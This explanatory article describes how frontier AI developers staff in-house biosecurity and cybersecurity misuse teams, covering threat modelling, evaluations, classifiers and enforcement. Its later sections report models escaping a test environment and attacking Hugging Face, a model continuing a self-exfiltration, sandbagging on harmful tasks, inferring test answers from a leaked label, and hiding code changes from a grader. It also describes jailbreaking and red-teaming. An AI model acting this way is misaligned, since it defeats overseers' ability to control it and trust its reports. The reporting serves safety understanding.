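# Permanent biosecurity and cybersecurity teams inside frontier AI developers

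## What an in-house misuse team is and how developers came to hire one

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text and can then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision. That text includes scientific papers and security write-ups, so a model that can help a graduate student fix a failed experiment may also help somebody who is trying to make a pathogen. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use, because it can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, said in OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* that the information behind a bioweapon is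 also the information behind the antidote or the vaccine.

An in-house misuse team is a group of permanent employees who assess and reduce the risk that people will use their company's models for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber harm. Developers have been hiring people to do this work full time since 2023. Some members are machine-learning engineers. Others are domain experts, meaning people whose main training is in the dangerous field itself, such as virologists, chemists, nuclear engineers and security researchers who break into computer systems. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team and a Safeguards team, OpenAI has (or had, as discussed later) a team called Preparedness, and Google DeepMind has a group for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks that also covers high-yield explosives. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations,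 DeepMind* gives the purpose as making launches less risky by building defences against misuse that could make a model "tangibly dangerous".

### Security staff, consultants and moderators

A misuse team does a different job from the company's security department, though both employ people who know how to attack computers. Security staff protect the developer's network, its customers' data and its model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could run anywhere). In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its own staff and use OpenAI's models to probe the company's defences. A misuse team studies how an ordinary customer could harm third parties with a model that nobody has stolen or broken into. The two jobs overlap when a model is stolen, because the thief can run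 it without the filters and account checks on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced its Preparedness team, listed how an attacker might use stolen weights among the questions the company had to answer.

Consultants do much the same work as a misuse team, but for a shorter time. OpenAI has used them at every stage of its work on biology. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), specialists in bioweapons and bioterrorism helped to shape its threat model (an account of who might cause harm, and by what steps), trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped to write and check its test data, and outside attackers then tried to defeat the finished defences. Governments also test models, through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Permanent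 staff have not replaced these outsiders, but they remain after a contract ends and can work on the next model. Some jobs fall between consultancy and permanent employment. Listings on DeepMind's job board have offered a chemist a 12-month contract and a nuclear engineer a two-year one.

Content moderation deals with the everyday abuse of a platform, such as harassment, spam and fraud. A reviewer with a good rulebook can recognise most of it on sight. A rulebook is not enough for a question about virus culture, where the harmful answer and the harmless one may differ by a detail that only a virologist would notice. OpenAI found that most of the people it hired to attack its models lacked the training to judge whether an answer on biology was harmful. Content moderation and misuse work do share some systems, though. When OpenAI's filters catch a suspicious exchange about biology, they block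 the answer and start an automated review, and some cases then go to a human reviewer, who needs to know some biology.

### The vocabulary of the work

The term *uplift* recurs in these teams' publications. It means how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. To measure it, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Anthropic's model Claude, and biodefence experts graded the results. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for the trial to find out the most the model could do. Developers often run such tests on a *helpful-only model*, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

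*Red-teaming* means testing a system by acting as an attacker would. OpenAI, for example, pairs biologists with people skilled at tricking models, because few people have both kinds of expertise.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. A team that tests successive checkpoints can watch a dangerous ability grow months before anyone outside the developer sees the model. OpenAI runs its evaluations during training for this reason.

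A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger protection. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until it is confident that it has reduced the risk enough.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop or limit misuse, including the model's own refusals, account checks, monitoring and enforcement. One important safeguard is the *classifier*, a separate model that reads the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's classifiers do this in real time and block a narrow class of information about weapons.

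### From outside advice to permanent posts

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released with the model in March 2023, describes the older arrangement. Starting in 2022, the company engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, to test the unreleased model. It used their findings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. The experts advised only on that model, and the arrangement did not commit anyone to do the same for its successor.

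Anthropic's first project in biology began in much the same way and ended with a decision to hire. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes how the company and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing Anthropic's model. That is about four weeks of full-time work for one person, which seems modest now.

The project started with threat models. To judge whether an answer was dangerous, the experts first had to specify which information mattered, how someone would combine it, and how accurately and how often the model would have to answer. Building a weapon takes many correct pieces of information in sequence, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. The experts then learned to converse with the model and to "jailbreak" it, which means phrasing requests so that it answers ones it was trained to refuse. They used a secure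 interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that cover the public version. Anthropic built quantitative tests from these sessions.

The model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most of the areas studied and more often in others. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to increase the danger. It judged that the help models gave a would-be attacker beyond the internet alone was probably small and growing fairly fast, and that without countermeasures the risk could become real in two to three years. It also reported that simple changes in training reduced harmful outputs and that classifiers made it harder to collect the chain of expert answers an attacker would need. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive to publish, so readers cannot verify much of this.

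Anthropic concluded that each dangerous field would need more than 100 hours of joint work between subject experts and language model specialists, partly because the subject experts have to learn how to get the best out of a model. It finished the project with more experiments to run than it had at the start. One that it thought very important, measuring how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with, say, a search engine, would need repeating with every new generation of models. This much continuing work calls for permanent staff rather than experts hired by the project. In the same post, Anthropic said it was building up a frontier red-teaming team and invited applications. It also called for impartial third parties to run such tests.

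OpenAI announced its Preparedness team three months later, in late October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The team was to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks in four areas: CBRN threats, cybersecurity, persuasion aimed at individuals, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human control. It started small, and DIGIT, a technology news site, noted two openings, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. OpenAI also ran a public competition for plausible ways to misuse its models, offering $25,000 in credits to each of up to ten winners, and said it would look for recruits among the best entrants.

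The team's first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He presented its work to a US Senate forum that December (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). He held the post for less than a year. Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, reported that OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement, and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, with Tejal Patwardhan running the team from day to day. In April 2025 Candela disclosed on LinkedIn that he had left the role some weeks earlier to work on healthcare uses of AI as a self-described intern. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, had taken over its governance.

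The company then searched for a head again. In late December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised the post and warned applicants that it would be stressful, according to Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025). Dylan Scandinaro took the job on 3 February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* emphasized that he came from a rival whose founders had left OpenAI over safety. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026) lists his nine months on Anthropic's technical staff, product management at Google DeepMind, and earlier work in robotics and software. Mądry's field was machine learning. Neither man came from biology, weapons or offensive security, so both had to learn those subjects from the domain experts who worked for them at OpenAI.

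Scandinaro's version of the team lasted about six months. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's head of safety was leaving and that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after some of its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, which agree that separate senior people are responsible for biological risk and for cyber risk. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and says that this arrangement is the Preparedness team. Nobody seems to have lost a job as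 a result, and Scandinaro turned to the risks of AI that improves itself.

While OpenAI rearranged its team, all three companies were advertising for narrower specialists. DeepMind had posted a biosecurity research job by around late 2024. Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, found Anthropic advertising in January 2026 for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and OpenAI for a research lead on chemical and biological risk. By July, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, among them an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. That count includes posts on financial scams, which are closer to ordinary moderation, so there were fewer openings for CBRN and cyber specialists. Anthropic told Axios that it names the exact harm in each job title because it could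 not otherwise attract the right candidates.

Google's posts for nuclear specialists drew wide notice on 20 October 2026, when *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) described a listing for nuclear experts with a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of working with a US government laboratory. An earlier, undated Google DeepMind advertisement sought a nuclear engineer to write radiological and nuclear safety tests, work it likened to setting exams for students, and said that the company used the results in deciding on releases. In August, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), Google was preparing to transfer 90 specialists who assess the risks of its Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, from DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations.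 Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported concern that the specialists would lose access and independence.

The work has been more permanent than the teams that do it. OpenAI put its Preparedness team under three heads in under three years and reorganised it at least twice, but throughout that time the company still needed someone to assess how dangerous a new model was in biology.

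### Why the need became permanent

Developers hired misuse teams partly because their safety frameworks turned occasional risk assessment into regular work. These documents, which developers began writing in 2023, name the dangers a company will test for and the thresholds at which it must do more. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each major model needs a decision under the framework, and someone has to prepare the evidence for it. At OpenAI, staff run the tests, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and the strength of the safeguards, company leaders decide on release, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) observes that every frontier developer's framework refers to biology.

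Companies made these promises largely to themselves and can cut them back. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that normally comes with a model, it explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, complained that the framework OpenAI revised that month had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of a model given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. If written rules were the only reason for these jobs, companies could eliminate many of the jobs by revising the rules.

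The stronger reason is that simple tests stopped being conclusive. If a model fails a written exam on dangerous biology, it is not going to guide a novice through the work, and a small staff can record the result and move on. A pass is much harder to interpret, because knowing the answers is not the same as being able to help someone at a laboratory bench. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them on a virology troubleshooting test, with the experts answering questions in their own specialities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop CBRN weapons, and it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution. This came 22 months after Anthropic had warned of a danger two to three years off, but it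 does not quite confirm the warning, because being unable to rule out a risk is much weaker evidence than observing it.

The tests that replace the exam are slow and need experts at every step. In the trials of bioweapons planning, people with access to Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. But the trials tested only written plans, and Anthropic called the method an imperfect proxy because it leaves out hands-on skill and access to materials. A laboratory trial in 2024 found no sign of uplift, but it had only eight participants and used basic procedures, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study. Results like these must be interpreted by people who know what a real attempt would involve, and the next model may be released before they agree.

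Cyber risk has followed a similar course, though it is easier to test because the whole attack can take place on computers. In December 2025, OpenAI said that some forthcoming models might pose a "high" cyber risk. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had rated a model "Critical" for the first time, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After such a rating, someone must design stronger safeguards, test them by attacking them, and keep them running.

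Developers also have a commercial reason to hire these teams. Konrad noticed the advertisements for chemical weapons experts just after Anthropic and OpenAI had expanded further into health and the life sciences. A company that wants drug developers as customers has to answer nearly all of their questions and block only the few dangerous ones, so it needs staff who can tell which those are. A company with no interest in selling to biologists could instead block most questions about biology.

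## The jobs domain experts do inside a developer

Telling dangerous questions from harmless ones involves at least five jobs, which developers usually split among several people. Threat modellers work out who might cause harm and what currently stops them. Evaluators measure what a model can do. Policy writers set the rules for how it should respond, engineers build classifiers to enforce those rules, and investigators look into accounts that seem to be breaking the rules. Most of the public detail about this work comes from job advertisements, which list duties but not hours, so any description of a normal week is partly inference.

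### Threat modelling

An expert writing a threat model looks for bottlenecks, the steps where a particular kind of attacker, such as a lone novice or a small trained group, usually fails. A language model helps a novice much more by getting them past a bottleneck than by repeating a textbook. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, lists the questions his colleagues start from: what it would mean for a model to be dangerous in a given field, how it could cause a catastrophe, and what abilities it would need.

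The work seems to be mostly reading, talking and writing. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, a job advertisement from around early 2025, describes days that might include sketching a threat model on a whiteboard with a national security expert. The scientist also reviews biosecurity research to determine what level of model capability should concern the company.

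Developers divide the path to a weapon in similar ways. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* lists five stages at which someone might misuse a model: planning, protocol design, procurement, troubleshooting and using the result. Google DeepMind's *Chemist* lists three bottlenecks for chemical weapons, which are obtaining the starting materials, making the agent and turning it into a weapon.

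The people who design tests need the threat model first to know which abilities matter. The two jobs overlap at Google DeepMind, where the *Threat Modeler Lead, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives* both builds threat models and designs evaluations. Engineers who build defences also use threat models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* must work with threat modellers so that the company's defences match what attackers are likely to do.

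### Capability evaluation

Evaluators test whether a model could help someone get past a bottleneck. Google DeepMind's chemist designs these tests for the three chemical bottlenecks, helps run them on new models, and briefs the executives who decide whether to release the models.

Nuclear specialists have an extra difficulty because much of what they would like to test is secret. In the listing that Wilkins described in October 2026, DeepMind asks for evaluations that are demonstrably unclassified and prefers candidates who can build them from "dual use science proxies for weapons topics". The expert tests the model on an open physics problem that draws on the same skills as the secret one. The test's value depends on the expert's judgment that the two problems are alike, which few people outside the weapons laboratories could check.

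Much of evaluation is engineering. Heaton describes colleagues who build sandboxes (isolated environments where they can safely run a model), software to analyse the results, and tools to get the best performance out of the model. A biosecurity scientist on his team might also design a test and then train a model further to see whether it becomes superhuman on it. This work guards against false negatives, where a model looks harmless because nobody tried hard enough to draw out its abilities.

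Cyber evaluators can use tests made for people. Throughout 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in security competitions designed mainly for humans. It often finished in the top quarter but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. A ranking against people is easier to interpret than a score on the company's own test, though real networks are messier than competitions.

The results go first to whoever decides on a release. Anthropic's biosecurity scientist also prepares briefings for policymakers, and OpenAI's red-teaming specialist condenses findings into short "risk calls" with recommended next steps. That specialist also manages OpenAI's bio bounty, which rewards outside researchers for finding biological risks in its models. The specialist makes the final biological assessment of each eligible submission before the company pays.

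### Writing the rules for model behaviour

The rule-writer's main product is a taxonomy, a structured list of kinds of request with a decision about how the model should handle each. OpenAI's job advertisement *Model Policy Manager* describes a senior post responsible for maintaining such a taxonomy for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI uses the taxonomy in its training data, tests and monitoring, so if the rule-writer leaves out a category, the company may not train the model on it, test for it, or notice when customers ask about it. A taxonomy that is too broad can block legitimate requests, and in the advertisement OpenAI asks for policies that reduce risk without "unnecessarily restricting beneficial research".

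OpenAI's Product Policy team writes a separate set of rules for customers. The biologist in the role of *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* writes usage rules and procedures for human reviewers, and advises on product launches. This person also helps decide which institutions should get access to more capable biological systems, and on what conditions. The job requires considering who the user is, where they work and how their behaviour changes over time, as well as what they typed. A question that the model should refuse from an anonymous account might be acceptable from a laboratory that OpenAI has vetted.

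Either policy writer probably spends most of a normal week on borderline cases. An engineer or a reviewer finds an example the rules don't settle, and the policy writer decides it, sometimes after asking an outside specialist. The decision then becomes part of the next version of the rules.

### Building classifiers

At Anthropic, scientists who build classifiers for biological and chemical weapons work on a Safeguards team called Dangerous Asymmetric Harms. Anthropic's job posting *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* calls for deep knowledge of the field and the ability to write production code. The scientist trains classifiers to separate legitimate research from possible weapons development, maintains their training data, and uses laboratory data to improve their accuracy. The scientist also builds tools that let biodefence experts set up new tests quickly, and contributes to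 the risk assessments behind release decisions.

OpenAI's cyber post is closer to ordinary machine-learning engineering. Candidates must have experience with deep learning and with building safeguards at scale, while a background in cybersecurity is "nice to have". The engineer decides how to balance the range of attacks a defence covers against delay, users' privacy and the model's usefulness. The engineer relies mainly on colleagues for knowledge of attackers. This may work well enough, but an engineer who misunderstands a threat model can build an efficient defence against the wrong threat.

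Google DeepMind's equivalent engineers work in its Frontier Safety Mitigation team, which is part of its Gemini Safety team. They train defences into the model and build others outside it. At all three companies, product teams have to deal with the consequences, since an overly strict classifier blocks their customers.

### Investigating suspicious accounts

Investigators see what people do with a released model. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) describes an analyst who reviews flagged accounts for signs of cyberattacks, malware development and other offensive work, and decides what action to take under the company's usage policies. The analyst passes new, ambiguous or severe cases to more senior colleagues. The analyst may have to respond at weekends and on holidays, and some of the material is disturbing.

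Each decision deals with one account, but the analyst also reports gaps in the rules to the people who write them and tells the engineers when a classifier has flagged an innocent customer or missed a guilty one. Without these reports, the rule-writers would have to rely on threat models and tests, which experts put together before they knew how the public would use the model.

### Where each developer puts these jobs

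The names of teams only roughly match the jobs, and several jobs have more than one home.

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Frontier Red Team | Several teams, including Product Policy | CBRN threat-modelling lead |
| Capability evaluation | Frontier Red Team; Safeguards | Preparedness; Intelligence and Investigations | CBRN team |
| Rules | Safeguards | Model Policy for the model; Product Policy for customers | CBRN team helps to define categories of harm |
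| Classifiers and other defences | Safeguards | Preparedness | Frontier Safety Mitigation |
| Suspicious accounts | Safeguards | Intelligence and Investigations | Google Threat Intelligence Group, which is outside DeepMind |

At Anthropic the main division is between the Frontier Red Team, which studies what models can do, and Safeguards, which controls what customers do with them. The Frontier Red Team is unusual for a technical group because it has been part of the policy organisation. In February 2025 Heaton described it as belonging to both policy and research, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a 2026 job advertisement, placed it in policy alone. In March 2026 Anthropic combined it with two other research teams to form the Anthropic Institute, under its co-founder Jack Clark. The Institute is meant to inform the public about what the company learns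 from building its models. A separate Public Policy team, under Sarah Heck, argues for Anthropic's positions on matters such as export controls.

OpenAI's Preparedness and Model Policy teams are part of a larger group called Safety Systems. According to OpenAI's advertisements, Preparedness measures capabilities, keeps safeguards on schedule, and maintains the company's framework of thresholds. It isn't clear from the advertisements how work is divided after the disputed reorganisation of July 2026. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* allows for the domain experts who help with evaluations to be either employees or outsiders, so the team may not have a biologist of its own.

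Google DeepMind's CBRN team is part of a larger team called Responsible Development and Innovation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the transfer of the company's AI responsibility staff in early September. The nuclear listing in October still named the old team and DeepMind, so the work apparently continues regardless of who the staff now report to.

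### One finding, from the laboratory bench to the release meeting

A fictional case shows how the jobs fit together. Maya, a biologist at a developer, is testing a checkpoint of its next model. She describes a laboratory fault that has caused most novices to fail at a certain procedure. Earlier models gave her generic advice, but this one identifies the cause.

She takes the answer to the colleague who maintains the threat model. He wants to know whether an attacker would ever reach this step, and whether the next step is just as hard. If it is, an attacker who gets past the fault will just fail a few weeks later, and the finding may not matter much. In this case it does matter, because the threat model was built on the assumption that the fault would stop nearly everyone without training, so the company had worried less about the later steps.

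One good answer could be luck, so Maya writes 40 versions of the problem, some with misleading details, and an answer key. The previous model solves 4 and the new one solves 31. She also wants to watch novices attempt a harmless version of the procedure, some with the model and some with only the internet. Recruiting and supervising them will take until after the planned release, so she starts the trial and reports the results from the written problems for now.

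The policy writer first wants the model to refuse all questions about the fault. Maya points out that students run into it every day while working with harmless organisms, and that a refusal would annoy thousands of them without improving safety. They agree that the model should help with ordinary work and withhold help when the conversation points to one of a short list of dangerous agents. Maya still objects that a careful attacker wouldn't mention the agent. They add other warning signs and decide that vetted laboratories can apply for an exemption.

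An engineer then needs examples of conversations on both sides of the line, so Maya labels several hundred. The first classifier blocks a lot of veterinary students because their questions mention animal diseases, so she finds more examples of innocent veterinary work. After two more rounds, the classifier blocks far fewer students and still catches nearly all the dangerous conversations in the test.

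Maya writes two pages of advice on the release. She describes what the new model can do that the old one couldn't, how well the defences performed, and what nobody knows yet, including whether novices can physically carry out the model's advice. She recommends releasing the model only with the classifier switched on, but somebody else makes the decision. At Google DeepMind, for instance, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026).

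Six weeks later, an investigator notices an account that has asked small, innocent-looking questions about the fault over many days. The classifier checked each conversation separately and flagged none of them. The case goes back to the policy writer and then to Maya, who has moved on to the next checkpoint.

In a small company, Maya might do most of this herself. In a larger one, five people might handle the finding, each relying on the previous person's notes. The policy writer in the story would have written a much worse rule without knowing that students run into the same fault.

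### Staff who also do product or defensive work

Some real jobs only partly fit the definition of an in-house misuse team. Google DeepMind has advertised for a biosecurity researcher who would develop threat models for biological AI tools and also help colleagues find new machine-learning methods for the sciences. The first duty is misuse work and the second is product research, though both use the same knowledge. The same test can also serve both purposes. If a model scores 31 out of 40 on Maya's problems, a misuse team can use the result to assess risk, and a manager who wants a better laboratory assistant will welcome it.

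It makes more sense to classify the work than the person doing it. Work counts as misuse work if it measures or limits the harm that people could do with the developer's models. A biologist whose only task is to make a model better at biology is therefore not doing misuse work, even if she used to study dangerous pathogens. A stricter definition that excluded anyone with a duty to make the product more useful would exclude most of the people who write the rules. For example, OpenAI's biosecurity policy manager has to enable legitimate life-science work as well as prevent misuse, and its *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* has to help defenders use the company's tools effectively.

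The Frontier Red Team's security research is harder to classify. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the team used Claude to search the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser for vulnerabilities, and later tested whether Claude could develop exploits for them on its own. The exploit test is a capability evaluation. The search helps Mozilla and also limits misuse, because once Mozilla has repaired a flaw, nobody can use Claude to exploit it in an updated browser. This research also differs from the work of Anthropic's own security department, because the software belongs to Mozilla.

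Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2026) takes this kind of work much further. The team runs Project Glasswing, part of its effort to defend the world's software against increasingly capable models, and publishes research on flaws and how to exploit them. Its new leader will build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically, and will advise on how Claude is trained and who should get access to its most advanced abilities. Advising on training and access is clearly work on preventing misuse. The repair systems are more ambiguous, because attackers can also use such tools to find flaws. They are also good publicity for Claude, so Anthropic would have a reason to build them even if it had no interest in preventing misuse.

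Other defensive projects fall outside the definition. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) and its sister company Isomorphic Labs set out how they would use AI to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Detecting an outbreak sooner doesn't change what somebody can do with Gemini, though it could save many lives. Red teams also do some work that doesn't concern misuse. Anthropic's red team has published experiments in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and helped staff work with a robot dog. Counting the members of such teams would therefore overstate how many of them work on preventing misuse, and would leave out the policy writers and investigators who do the same work under other names.

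## Early access to unfinished models and speed of iteration

A consultant biologist can do most of this work, so it isn't obvious why a developer should put one on the payroll. The main argument for doing so concerns access and time. It has four premises:

1. A developer has to judge a model's risk repeatedly during training, because a single test at the end is not enough.
2. The most informative kinds of access (to checkpoints, helpful-only models, the model's written reasoning, further training and the training data) are hard to give to outsiders.
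3. A finding helps only if it changes the training or the safeguards before release.
4. Knowledge of a family of models builds up in the people who test it.

If these premises are all true, a developer needs domain experts who work beside the people training the model, already have access to it, and will stay for the next one. Recent system cards contain evidence on each premise, and some of it suggests the wording above is too strong.

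### Testing during training

Claude Opus 4 is a well-documented early case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes tests on "multiple" checkpoints, which the company calls snapshots, but does not give the exact number. Some had gone through safety training, some were helpful-only, and the last were candidates for release. Staff generally repeated every test on each snapshot.

Some snapshots did better on CBRN tests and others on cyber tests or autonomous work, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores of all the snapshots and based its judgment partly on the trend during training. This was cautious, because an ability that seems to vanish from one snapshot to the next may only have become harder to draw out. A consultant who arrives in the final two weeks sees only one snapshot and so can't observe the trend.

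By September 2026 Anthropic was still testing this way, though its account of the details was inconsistent. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In one passage, Anthropic states that it ran all its catastrophic-risk tests on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it states that it ran the chemical and biological tests on several snapshots, and that the human experts generally tested an earlier helpful-only one. The second account is more detailed and probably correct. Anthropic considers the slightly earlier snapshot representative of the final model.

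Another reason for OpenAI to test early is that a sufficiently capable model can be dangerous inside the company before any customer uses it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model even when only staff use it. OpenAI's judgment of a model can also change quickly, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated Critical for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out critical abilities. OpenAI then tightened security around the unfinished model, which it could not have done if it had waited to test until the week before launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it encrypted checkpoints, monitored every use of the model with tools, and paused any work that didn't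 meet the new rules.

### Kinds of access

A customer can test a finished model by asking it questions. A tester inside the company may have five other kinds of access.

| Access | What a tester can learn from it | Why a developer hesitates to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints | When an ability or a fault first appears | A thief could use a copy, and competitors would learn what is coming |
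| Helpful-only model | The most the model can do | It will answer dangerous requests |
| Written reasoning | Whether the model is holding back, or has guessed the answer from a clue | It may help competitors to copy the model |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | Whether a little extra training would bring out a hidden ability | It requires computing power and close access to the model |
| Training data | Where a behaviour came from | Some of it belongs to customers and other companies |

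Refusals are the simplest reason for testers to want more access than customers have. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. Astra got 63.33% right, well below OpenAI's expert benchmark of 80%, but it declined to answer many of the questions. If OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, the score rises to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, and a tester who knew only the lower one could easily conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

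A helpful-only model narrows this gap because it answers requests that a safety-trained model might refuse. OpenAI reports scores from such a model for its tests of more advanced biological design. Careful testers need both kinds of model, though, because helpful-only models can also fall short. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, and the safety-trained version of Opus 4 scored higher than the helpful-only versions on one long virology task.

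Reading a model's reasoning can reveal faults in the model and in the test itself. Anthropic read samples of Opus 4's reasoning from its dangerous-capability tests, looking for signs that the model was hiding what it could do. It found none in most of them. But on a test that asked for detailed instructions for synthesising influenza, the helpful-only model planned to give a less detailed answer in about 2% of cases because it considered the request harmful. Customers could read most of the released model's reasoning, but they had no helpful-only version to compare it with.

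OpenAI found a fault in one of its own tests in much the same way. The test presented five candidate proteins, only one of which bound to its target, and was meant to conceal from the model that there was only one. OpenAI's staff read transcripts and found that some interim checkpoints had inferred this from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has decided to retire the test. The released model scored zero on it, so someone who tested only that version might never have noticed the leak.

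Explaining some faults requires searching the training data. An early snapshot of Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company that Anthropic's researchers had invented for an experiment on deceptive models. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment, which had entered the training data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Staff largely removed the behaviour by adding training examples. An outsider could have noticed the references but would have had to guess the cause. Anthropic could not simply have given outsiders the data, which included non-public material from other companies and conversations from customers who had agreed to let them be used.

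Records of the training process are also useful, because some tests cannot be built without them. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automated grader. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic turned records of those sessions into a test. It asked later models to summarise the work, using a prompt that did not mention the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them 96.2% of the time.

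There is less public evidence about the effects of further training. OpenAI warns that its scores are a lower bound on what a model can do, partly because additional fine-tuning might bring out more capabilities. This matters most if somebody steals the model's weights, since the thief could then train the model further for as long as they liked.

### Getting a finding into the model

Early snapshots of Anthropic's Opus 4 would obey almost any instruction in the system prompt, which is the text a business gives a model before users type anything. When testers set one up as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic's staff investigated and found that they had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that contained harmful system prompts. This was not the whole cause, so they restored the examples and also changed the training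 in several other ways. The finished model very rarely behaved like this.

In scenarios where the model believed it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally carried on with the escape. Anthropic found that its ordinary training did little to discourage this. Staff found the problem before release, but so late that the specific remedy they added left most of it in the released model. The company decided that its security was good enough to prevent a real escape.

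OpenAI dealt with the same difficulty in 2026 by delaying parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, according to the company. Among other changes, it trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of such attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast testers are therefore most valuable to a company that won't postpone a launch, since one that is willing to wait can make good use of slower testers.

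Findings can help after release too. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten a classifier or ban an account the day after launch. Findings can also help with the next model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and it planned to use what it had learned about the model in releasing later ones. Findings are still more useful before release, because retraining a model takes longer than adjusting a filter and nobody can undo the harm that occurs in the meantime.

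### How many rounds fit into six weeks

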